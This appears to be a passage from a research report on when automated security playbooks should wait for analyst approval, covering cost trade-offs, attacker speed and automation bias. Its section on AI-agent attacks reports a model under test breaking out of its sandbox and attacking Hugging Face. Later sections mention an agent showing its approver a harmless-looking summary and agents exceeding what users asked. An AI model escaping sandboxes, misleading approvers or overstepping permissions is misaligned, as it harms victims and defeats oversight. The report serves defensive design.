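| Isolate a production server | Customers and staff lose a service | Reconnect it, but lost orders don't return | Ask |
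| Wipe a machine | Its data and the evidence on it are gone | Restore from a backup, if there is one | Always ask |

The same action can belong in different rows on different days. The payroll laptop is an ordinary laptop for most of the month, but it is closer to a production server on the day it sends the payment file. Even a lookup can be harmful. If it uploads a suspicious file to a public scanning service and the file turns out to be a salary spreadsheet, the SOC can't take it back.

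Disabling an administrator account is the hardest case in the table. An intruder can do more damage with that account than with almost any other, so waiting is dangerous, but disabling it by mistake could lock out the people who would fix the error. A SOC can make the choice easier by keeping a second administrator account that no playbook can disable.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple comparison of costs can help with the cases in the middle. Suppose a playbook is about to take an action, and its builder has to choose between acting at once and asking an analyst first. The choice depends on seven quantities:

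- *p*, the probability that the attack is real
- *D*, the damage if the playbook acts and there was no attack
- *L*, the loss from waiting for an answer during a real attack
- *M*, the further loss if the analyst refuses and a real attack continues
- *a*, the share of wrong actions that the analyst approves
- *m*, the share of necessary actions that the analyst refuses
- *r*, the cost of the review itself

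*L* and *M* are extra losses compared with containing the attack immediately, so they already account for the disruption that containment causes during a real attack.

If the playbook acts at once, the SOC pays only when there was no attack, which costs *(1 − p)D* per incident on average. If the playbook asks first, the average cost is:

*pL + pmM + (1 − p)aD + r*

The first two terms come from real attacks, in which the SOC always loses something by waiting and sometimes loses much more because the analyst refuses. The third term covers wrong actions that the analyst approves anyway. Asking is cheaper than acting at once when:

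*(1 − p)(1 − a)D > pL + pmM + r*

The left side is the damage that the analyst prevents by refusing wrong actions, and the right side is what the gate costs.

This example uses invented values: a 90% probability of a real attack, a 10% rate of wrong approvals, a 5% rate of wrong refusals, a $20,000 loss from waiting, a $1,000,000 loss from an attack that continues, and a $50 review. The right side is $18,000 + $45,000 + $50 = $63,050.

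| Case | Gate prevents | Gate costs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, where a wrong isolation costs $500 | $45 | $63,050 | Act at once |
| Production server, where it costs $2,000,000 | $180,000 | $63,050 | Ask |
| The same server, with an analyst who approves 95% of wrong actions and refuses no necessary ones | $10,000 | $18,050 | Act at once |

In the last row, the analyst approves nearly everything, so the gate delays the response to real attacks and stops almost no mistakes. Removing the gate would save money, but improving the review would save far more. The server's gate breaks even once the analyst catches about 9% of the wrong isolations, assuming no wrong refusals, or about 32% at a wrong-refusal rate of 5%. The next section covers how often analysts catch such mistakes in practice.

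Wrong refusals account for most of the $63,050, and the gate would still cost $45,050 if the analyst answered instantly. A SOC that wants cheaper gates may therefore gain more from putting better evidence in the approval request than from getting analysts to answer faster.

### How the evidence changes the answer

With the other values unchanged, the probability of an attack determines how damaging a wrong action has to be before it is worth asking:

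| Probability of a real attack | Ask if a wrong action would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | $1,600 |
| 50% | $78,000 |
| 90% | $700,000 |
| 99% | $7.7 million |

A payroll deadline should delay the isolation of a laptop only when the evidence of an attack is weak. Suppose isolating the payroll laptop on payment day would cost $100,000 in emergency transfers and penalties. The playbook should still isolate it immediately if the SOC is 90% sure of an attack, but should first request an analyst's approval if the SOC is only 50% sure.

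The probability has to come from a verdict, not a severity label or a priority score. A classifier's score of 0.9 can be used only if about nine in ten incidents with that score turn out to be attacks. The example's $1,000,000 is probably too high for many alerts, because it assumes that nothing else would reveal the attack. At Sophos, other alerts from the same event exposed nearly all the attacks that the classifier was known to have closed. If a second alert would probably arrive within the hour, a wrong refusal costs less, and so does the approval gate.

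The comparison also applies only if the playbook would act without an approval gate. If the evidence about the shop server is weak, leaving it online may do less harm than isolating it. The choice is then between asking for approval and doing nothing.

A SOC needs only rough estimates of these amounts, and only for the few systems whose failure would stop the business. The people who run those systems can usually supply them. Nobody can estimate the amounts precisely, but the decision about approval would be the same whether an outage of the shop cost $1.5 million or $2 million.

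### Containing a little while waiting

A playbook can take a smaller step while an analyst decides whether to approve full containment. On the shop server, it could block outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses for 15 minutes. Customers could still place orders, but an intruder would find it harder to send stolen data out.

Such a measure is worthwhile if *p* times the loss it prevents exceeds *(1 − p)* times the cost of the disruption it causes. Suppose the block cuts the loss from waiting from $20,000 to $5,000, but causes $10,000 of disruption if there was no attack. If the probability of an attack is 90%, the block prevents an average of $13,500 in losses and causes an average of $1,000 in disruption. The block doesn't help when the analyst wrongly refuses the response, because the playbook lifts the block after a refusal.

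Temporary measures need an end date. Without one, another analyst may find a firewall block months later and not know why it is there. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) lists the duration of a containment measure among the criteria for choosing it. Its examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts two weeks and a permanent solution.

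Narrowing an action can reduce the damage, just as shortening it can. Microsoft can "contain" a user by blocking the account's activity on protected devices without disabling the account. For critical machines, it also has blocking methods meant to stop an attack from spreading without taking the whole machine offline. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes this as containment based on the device's role. If a narrow action would stop the attack, the SOC may not need to require approval.

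A SOC sometimes delays containment on purpose. It can redirect an intruder to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can watch the intruder and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the delay to compromise other systems, and they advise talking to the legal department first.

### How fast attackers move

The harm from waiting depends on what the attacker does in the meantime. In the payroll gate described earlier, the first analyst has 15 minutes to answer and a second person has another 15, so the wait can last 30 minutes. That does fairly little harm if the intruder needs 40 minutes to reach the salary database, but if the intruder needs only 20, the data may be gone before anyone answers.

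CrowdStrike (2026), which sells automated protection, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another system, which it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data started leaving the network within four minutes. The report doesn't say how many intrusions were much slower or faster than average, but a SOC that takes half an hour to approve an isolation should expect some attackers to have reached another system by then.

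One criminal group often breaks in and then passes the access to another, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22-second figure measures only the hand-off, which is nearly immediate because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The ransomware may come much later. Kutscher sensibly advises treating a routine malware alert as a warning of something worse and dealing with it before the second group starts work. Isolating an ordinary laptop at once fits that advice.

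In the same investigations, the median time between break-in and detection was 14 days, up from 11. Another half hour can still matter after that long, because the alert that exposes the intruder may come from the last stage of the attack, when the intruder starts copying or encrypting data.

### Attacks run by AI agents

Language-model agents can shorten the time between an attacker's steps, because they read the result of one command and immediately choose the next. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, observed an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which an agent ran the stages after the break-in. The agent found a key to an internal server and copied an entire database in under two minutes. The whole attack took less than an hour, according to Security Magazine.

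A 15-minute approval gate could have worked in that attack if an early alert had triggered it, since most of the hour was still to come. It would have been useless if the copying of the database had triggered it. The choice of action also matters as much as its speed. The agent sent 12 requests to the victim's cloud account from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. Cancelling the stolen credentials would have stopped all 12, but blocking one address would no longer have made a difference by the time an analyst approved it.

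Other attacks with AI agents took longer:

- An attacker harvested thousands of logins in under six hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. A person had written the prompt and the agents' instructions.
- Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents did about two weeks' worth of intrusion work in less than 10 hours. A person set the objectives and made the major decisions.
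- Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports on a lone attacker who compressed weeks of work into 72 hours.

Half an hour is a small part of any of these attacks, so a SOC that noticed one early had time to ask for approval. But a person who approves one action at a time may not keep up with an automated attacker. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke out of its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jones reports in *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk* that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions in under five days. That is more than two a minute, or about 35 during a 15-minute wait for approval.

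The attacker in Unit 42's investigation also used agents to set up many ways back in, through login keys, cloud accounts and software-release systems. Disabling one account would have left the others open. Unit 42 therefore recommends playbooks that revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze release systems and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. The advice makes sense for this attack, though Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells software that runs such playbooks. Some of these actions would be very disruptive if the alert were false. Freezing the release systems stops every developer in the company from releasing software, so the playbook could revoke the stolen credentials immediately but wait for an analyst's approval before the freeze.

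Reports differ on how independently AI acted in these attacks. CyberScoop quotes a Sysdig researcher who says that a model's decisions drove a June 2026 ransomware attack "end-to-end", but it adds that the agent didn't complete every step. An attack's speed matters more than the AI's independence when deciding which responses should wait for approval. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes an August 2026 campaign in which an attacker went from a first foothold to control of a company's accounts "within minutes". The attacker had probably used AI to prepare the exploits, but that is weak evidence that AI also made the takeover fast.

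According to TechRadar, Google's researchers also found that attack agents currently give up stealth for speed. A noisy attack produces more alerts and therefore stronger evidence, which makes it safer to respond without analyst approval. This may not last, because the researchers expect the agents to become stealthier.

All these accounts come from security vendors or from news reports about them, and vendors tend to publish their most dramatic cases. The accounts are good evidence that an attack can move faster than a slow approval, but they don't show how often this happens.

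### When the response causes the outage

Even a minor action, such as quarantining a file, can do much more damage than the table of actions suggests if software wrongly repeats it across a whole company. In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a faulty update that made its software misidentify a core Windows file as a virus and quarantine it without asking anyone. Large numbers of Windows XP computers at affected companies lost their network connections or kept restarting.

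A playbook could do the same with isolation. Suppose the IT department installs a new support tool overnight, a detection rule flags it as an intruder's tool, and the playbook isolates 800 laptops before anyone arrives at work. At the earlier estimate of $500 per isolation, the total is $400,000, not counting the cost of lost work. The staff who would reconnect the laptops may also be cut off.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services. The shorter version for executives says the disruption could be significant and that automated actions can hinder the people responding to an incident. Neither version gives figures or names an organisation where this happened, so a SOC can't use them to estimate how likely such an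 outage is.

A simple protection is to limit how many actions a playbook can take without approval. For example, it could isolate up to five devices in ten minutes, then need approval for the sixth. The limit would also delay the response to fast-spreading ransomware, so the playbook should phone an analyst when it reaches the sixth device. The request should show what the first five devices have in common, so that the analyst can tell a spreading attack from a faulty rule.

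### Outages that an attacker provokes

An attacker can also cause an outage by setting off the SOC's own playbooks. Suppose a playbook disables any account that has 20 failed logins in a minute. Anyone who knows the payroll employee's username can lock her out on payment day by entering wrong passwords, without breaking in.

Blocking addresses has a similar weakness, because a sender can forge the source address with some network protocols. An attacker could send suspicious traffic that appears to come from the company's bank, and the playbook would then block the bank.

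In both examples the alert correctly identifies an attack on the company, but the action is still wrong. High confidence in the verdict doesn't prevent this error, so a SOC that uses the cost comparison should define *p* as the probability that the action is needed, which can be much lower than the probability of an attack.

Several design choices make this trick harder. The playbook can require evidence that an outsider can't easily fake, such as a successful login from a new device, before it disables an account. Temporary blocks limit how long a forged address can do harm. The SOC can also keep a list of accounts, servers and partner addresses that no playbook may act on without approval.

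Such a list shouldn't exempt those systems from containment entirely, because intruders want to reach important servers and could work without interruption on an exempt one. Requiring an analyst's approval keeps containment available. But an attacker can abuse this requirement by triggering so many requests that the on-call analyst starts to approve or ignore them without reading them. Grouping requests about the same account or device reduces that risk.

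### How much software should do alone

Some security teams want a person to approve every action that could seriously disrupt the business. Their best argument is that people have facts the software lacks. The payroll playbook may have no record that the payment file is due at noon, or that the employee's manager confirmed the trip by phone an hour ago. A person can also notice that an alert looks staged, and can explain the decision afterwards to a customer or a regulator. Requiring approval also limits the harm a language-model agent can do if it follows instructions planted by an attacker.

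Finding an approver who understands both the attack and the system is difficult, especially at night. The more often a SOC asks for approval, the more likely its analysts are to grant it out of habit, as in the server example with 95% wrong approvals.

Another approach is to let the software act while a person supervises and can stop or reverse its actions. The response then doesn't have to wait for someone to answer a message, and people can spend their time on the few actions that look odd. Suppose each hour without the online shop costs $100,000. If a supervisor notices a wrong isolation and reverses it within six minutes, the mistake costs about $10,000 instead of $2 million. At that cost, the earlier comparison favours acting at once.

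Supervision works only if someone is watching and can undo the action in time. A supervisor who reads the notification at 9 a.m. can't recover the shop's overnight sales, and nobody can reverse a disk wipe. The SOC should therefore base its estimate of *D* on how long its staff have taken to reverse past mistakes, including at night.

A third view is that software should act immediately and without human supervision in narrow situations it has been shown to recognise. The case is strongest for ransomware, where minutes matter and many systems show the same signs at once. Antivirus programs have quarantined known malware this way for decades, and few people would want to approve every file. The McAfee update shows that even this familiar action needs tests and limits.

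These views differ mainly on actions such as disabling an ordinary account. Almost everyone would let a playbook look up an address without approval, and almost no one would let it wipe a server. For the actions in between, someone who trusts the verdicts and doubts the analysts will want fewer approval gates, while someone who trusts the analysts will want more. A SOC can settle much of this by measuring how often the verdicts and the analysts are wrong on its own incidents.

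### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is an example of immediate action on a large scale. It is part of Microsoft Defender, so customers configure it but don't write it as they would a playbook. It works in three stages:

1. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident.
2. It identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls.
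3. It contains them while the attack is still going on.

The actions include blocking traffic to and from a device, disabling an account and, in a preview version, isolating a device for a limited time. Staff can exclude users, devices and addresses, but Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. They can also reverse any action. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an analyst selects the contained device or account in the incident and releases it.

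Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, and says it keeps confidence in these containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. It accepts about 90% for the verdicts in Copilot Guided Response, which only advises an analyst.

By the earlier estimates, the 99% figure would justify isolating even the shop server without waiting for approval, because asking first would be cheaper only if a wrong action cost more than $7.7 million. That conclusion depends on whether the 99% applies to the particular customer and action. Microsoft gives no sample size and no separate figures for disabling accounts and isolating devices. A company whose IT staff use the same remote-control tools as ransomware gangs could have many more false alarms than the average customer.

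At 99% precision, 100 of 10,000 containments would be wrong. A customer with three containments a year might never see a wrong one, but another customer could lose its main server to one. Precision excludes attacks that the feature missed, so it doesn't measure how much protection customers get.

Microsoft's process for introducing new detectors is more convincing than the precision figure alone. Microsoft tests each detector in audit mode, then releases it gradually, and its experts keep reviewing what the feature does. It can also learn from incidents at many customers. A SOC that writes its own ransomware playbook lacks that data, so it can't assume the same precision just because its playbook takes the same action.

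### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance supports automatic containment but leaves most decisions about approval to each organisation. *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes 2025 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and other partners. That guidance states that automated responses can match the speed of automated attacks and that a SOAR platform will never replace human responders.

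The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes the staff an organisation may need to decide which actions should wait for approval: security professionals to decide which parts of a response to automate, engineers to design the automation, developers to work out how it could affect in-house products, and legal or risk experts to consider the consequences. Involving them is useful because a SOC analyst may not know what else depends on the server that a playbook is about to isolate. The guidance does not list specific actions that need approval.

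The Australian Signals Directorate also considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations with a new SIEM or an inexperienced security team. It tells executives to make sure the SIEM raises accurate alerts before they add automated responses. An organisation that can't yet estimate *p* in the cost comparison shouldn't let software act on it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 in April 2025. In it, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised device to an isolated network or stopping an infected container (a packaged application that runs separately from others). They also suggest considering whether to authorise outside companies to act in advance, for example so that an internet provider can respond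 to a flood of traffic without a phone call.

Nelson and colleagues list automatic containment as a "consideration" but make the stronger recommendation that incident handlers be able to choose and carry out containment themselves, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic measures. A SOC therefore shouldn't build a system in which only the playbook can isolate a device, although the recommendation doesn't require human approval before every automatic action.

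NIST's advice could also make approval gates faster. Nelson and colleagues note that people can choose containment actions more quickly if the organisation has set criteria beforehand. Their suggested factors include how critical the system is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. An analyst who gets a request at 3 a.m. could then check the shop server against a short list instead of working out what an hour offline would cost.

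In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published joint advice on AI agents. Jones, of the security company Tanium, says its central question is whether an organisation can understand, monitor and contain what its agents do. According to Darktrace, another security company, guidance from CISA and the same partners warned that agents can accumulate privileges and behave in ways that are hard to predict.

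Both summaries cover agents in general, not just security agents. A SOC can restrict its agent the same way it restricts a playbook, by giving it an account with permission to isolate laptops but not servers.

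## How well analysts judge what they are asked to approve

An analyst can improve a decision by using information the software lacks, for example after phoning the payroll employee's manager and learning about a business trip. An analyst can also interpret the same evidence better, for example by recognising the script as last night's IT repair. An analyst who only reads the agent's summary, finds it reasonable and clicks "approve" does neither, so the approval doesn't improve the decision.

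All three leave the same entry in the log. To tell them apart, a SOC has to compare how often its analysts approve correct recommendations with how often they approve wrong ones. If both figures are 95%, an approval is no evidence that the action was right.

### Two minutes per request

Suppose an analyst receives 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, or 1.8 if breaks, handovers and the analyst's own investigations take two hours. Checking the leave calendar and reaching a manager by phone could easily take ten minutes per request, and at that pace 48 requests would fill the whole shift.

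Attention also fades over a shift. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, report that a trained and motivated analyst can start to miss threats in under 20 minutes. Researchers have replicated this kind of decline many times since the first studies of wartime radar operators. The 20-minute figure is less certain, because it comes from a laboratory task in which 20 people watched for three memorised network addresses and a line on a graph, which is much simpler than judging an isolation request.

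Rare errors make the problem worse. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport baggage screening, reports that when 2% of X-ray images contain a target instead of 50%, people look at fewer objects, decide faster that nothing is there and find a smaller share of the targets. An accurate recommender puts an approver in the same position. If it is right 99% of the time, the 200 requests contain two mistakes, and at 99.9% the analyst gets one mistaken request every five shifts.

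Better recommendations are still worth having. If a model makes ten mistakes and the analyst catches half, five get through. If a better model makes two, only two get through even when the analyst catches neither, though the approval gate then provides no protection.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: overlooking a problem the system failed to flag, and acting on its wrong advice. In a SOC, an analyst might miss an intruder in a payroll account because the system raised no alert, or approve isolating a healthy laptop because the system recommended it.

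### Planted mistakes in a phishing queue

The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft experiment with its own phishing agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 outside analysts each judge 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and a control group of 52 saw neither. A third group got the emails in the agent's order, with the likely phishing first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

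The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. Each queue contained one harmless email labeled "malicious" and one phishing email labeled "harmless", both with plausible explanations. He also told the analysts, accurately, that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "harmless" verdicts 95%.

| Agent's verdict | Agreed after seeing it | Reached the same verdict without it |
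|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts don't approve "malicious" verdicts without checking them, because they accepted the wrong ones about as often as the control group made the same mistake unaided. But each analyst saw only one email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, so the sample is too small to be sure. The true effect could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points fewer wrong acceptances to 24 points more.

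The result for wrong "harmless" verdicts is much clearer. Analysts who were shown such a verdict missed the phishing email 46% of the time, compared with 17% without it. The order of the queue may explain part of the gap, since the analysts shown the verdict met the email among a run of harmless ones. The third group had the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much of the gap came from the order, but Bono doesn't report it.

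The analysts with the agent took 50.5 minutes for the 25 emails and the control group took 56.9. Both groups therefore spent a little over two minutes per email, about the pace of an analyst with 200 requests. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes. Analysts with the agent spent longer on malicious emails (2.8 minutes, compared with 1.9 without it) and less time on harmless ones, though the difference for harmless emails could be chance.

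By a rough estimate from these figures, an analyst's agreement raised the probability that a "malicious" verdict was right from 80% to about 87%, and that a "harmless" verdict was right from 95% to 97%. The analysts therefore added a little information. With their error rates in the earlier cost comparison, immediate isolation would cost less than asking an analyst, even for the online shop's server at a 90% probability of attack. However, judging an email is a poor stand-in for judging a server.

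Bono recommends closing emails the agent labels harmless without analyst review, since analysts mostly agree with that label, but his data are decent evidence against doing so. When the agent wrongly labeled a phishing email harmless, analysts overruled it 54% of the time. With an agent that finds 80% of phishing, analysts who read the whole queue would catch about 81% of it, compared with 70% if they read only what the agent flagged. However, reading the emails the agent had not flagged took up most of the session.

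### Trials without wrong advice

Microsoft had already tested an assistant on a wider set of tasks. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (January 2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave a random half of their participants access to Copilot inside Microsoft Defender. They ran the trial twice, with 149 novices and then with 147 security professionals. In the guided-response task, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how to remedy an attack.

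| Guided-response task | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Time at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2.95 of 5 | 2.97 of 5 | 26.3% slower |
| Novices | 2.70 of 5 | 3.87 of 5 | 19.2% faster |

The novices' 43% gain in accuracy is large, but their gain in speed could be due to chance, as could the professionals' tiny gain in accuracy. Edelman and colleagues suggest that Copilot slowed the professionals because this was the shortest task and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Across the whole session, professionals were 7% more accurate and about 23% faster with Copilot.

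Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and Ndichu and colleagues classify it as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation. Edelman and colleagues also report no test with deliberately wrong advice, which is a bigger problem for judging approval because a novice who copied every answer from a good assistant would have scored well. The novices were also poor judges of how much Copilot had helped. They thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it finished only 5 minutes later, partly because many in that group gave up.

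Two accounts of a later trial also mention no condition in which the AI agent was wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested 148 participants on two cloud alerts, comparing those who used Dropzone AI, whose maker supported the project, with those who did not. Those with the agent finished 45% and 61% faster. The association's press release claims they were 22% and 29% more accurate, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives much smaller differences, with scores of 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%.

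### After fifty prompts

People who have to approve one request after another may stop reading them closely, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". Microsoft's phishing trial gave each person only 25 emails, too few to measure this. The closest large experiment involves programming.

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

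This result is alarming, and 50 requests is only a quarter of the shift described above. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an analyst who might cut off the payroll office. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, and the testers who reached 50 requests may be people who click faster. The company also used the experiment to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests, and it reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands.

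In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. This figure is harder to interpret because most requests are probably harmless. The same difficulty arises with analysts who nearly always keep Defender's default queue order.

An attacker can trigger needless approval requests, and can also wear analysts down by flooding a SIEM with harmless signals before the real intrusion. Guidetti and colleagues call this a "prevalence denial" attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a newer possibility, from Google DeepMind's work, in which an attacker gets an agent to show the person approving its actions a harmless-looking summary.

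### Radiologists, pathologists and cadets

Neither Microsoft trial asked analysts to approve or refuse a containment action that software had proposed. Studies in other fields can show how much wrong advice can influence experts, but not how much it influences SOC analysts.

The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

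Other experiments found much less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed the advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, and members of the public 18.2%.

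These figures measure different things, but it probably matters whether the task is an easy identification or a fine judgement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with strong effects had used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for SOCs, but the radiologists were also experts at their own job. A foreign sign-in with no other evidence is closer to an ambiguous mammogram than to an easy identification, and a tool that has been right all month has earned the same trust as one that has made ten correct suggestions.

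### Changing what the request shows

The most promising change to the approval request is to show the evidence first and hold back the recommendation until the analyst has recorded a judgement. In Bono's trial, among phishing emails with a false "harmless" verdict, analysts who never saw the verdict caught 83%, while those who saw it caught 54%. This supports the idea only indirectly, because Bono didn't test showing the verdict afterwards. An analyst might still drop a correct first judgement after learning that the agent disagrees. Holding back the recommendation would also lose some of the time that the agent saves.

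Showing the model's confidence sounds helpful, but the evidence for it is weak. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 |
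| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 |

The confidence bar alone did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much. Rajhans, who works at Palo Alto Networks, warns that the sample is small. Each participant judged four alerts per style, so the best and worst styles differ by about 17 decisions out of 96. The paper doesn't report separate results for alerts the AI got wrong, so the better explanations may have helped people follow good advice without helping them reject bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

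A confidence figure can also mislead when it is accurate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply a cost comparison to the choice between closing and escalating an alert. If investigating a harmless alert costs *C_FP* and closing a real attack costs *C_FN*, an analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least:

*t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)*

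If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, escalating an alert does less harm on average than closing it once the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees "15% likely to be an attack" might well close the alert anyway. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore propose showing a calibrated probability (one that matches how often such alerts turn out to be attacks), a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation based on the harm each kind of error would do.

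Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their screen design in a simulation with no human participants. They represented each design by a fixed probability threshold for escalating an alert: 50% for the ordinary screen, 70% for one with misleading confidence, and about 9% for their own. With one of their two models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 on the ordinary screen to 77 on theirs, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. Most of that change is to be expected from a much lower threshold. An extra safety rule escalates highly uncertain alerts, those with probabilities from 45% to 55%, but the 9% threshold already escalates them. Chowdhury and Tanvir leave a study with 40 participants for future work, so nobody knows yet whether analysts would follow the recommendation.

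None of these experiments directly tested the effect of telling approvers what an action would disrupt, but it is still worth doing because it takes only one line. Unlike a confidence score, "This laptop sends the payment file at noon" gives the approver a reason to phone the payroll office.

### Changing how analysts answer

If a SOC requires written reasons, it should require them for both approvals and refusals, and each reason should preferably cite a fact the analyst checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Analysts have the same incentive if refusing an isolation means filling in a form and approving it takes one click. Ndichu and colleagues cite fieldwork in working SOCs where an explicit structure for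 investigations made analysts more consistent, but this is related evidence at best, because analysts can also be consistently wrong.

Good evidence supports inserting recommendations known to be wrong as a way to measure analysts' attention. Bono and Anthropic both found failures this way that approval rates would have hidden. It is less clear whether the method also keeps analysts alert. The baggage research suggests that it could, because people find more targets when targets are less rare, but neither Bono nor Anthropic tested this. If one request in every 50 were planted, an analyst who handles 200 requests a shift would get four tests a shift, or 100 in five weeks. An analyst who caught 80 of those 100 would have a measured catch rate of 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points.

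The platform must never run the action when an analyst approves a planted request. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that testers saw. The SOC should also keep the answers out of the case history, or the next model will learn from incidents that never happened. Analysts may come to recognise tests that look artificial, so old false alarms with the details changed are better material than invented ones.

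Vendors often favor asking people to approve fewer, more important decisions. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Some data from Anthropic's coding agent supports this approach: users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangerous ones, since a person may reject a plan just to get a different design.

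In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% in the first group.

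The rules mostly failed because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, then approved the unwanted actions when the requests came. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The two groups differed in more than the number of requests, and the participants were not security analysts. Still, a SOC shouldn't expect its analysts to judge requests better just because they have fewer of them. The analysts also need to spend the time saved on checking the requests that remain.

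### Practice and skill

Junior analysts learn what harmless activity looks like by closing hundreds of routine alerts. If software closes those alerts, new analysts could miss the practice they need for their approval to be an effective safeguard. They could, for example, approve containments without ever having investigated an ordinary foreign sign-in.

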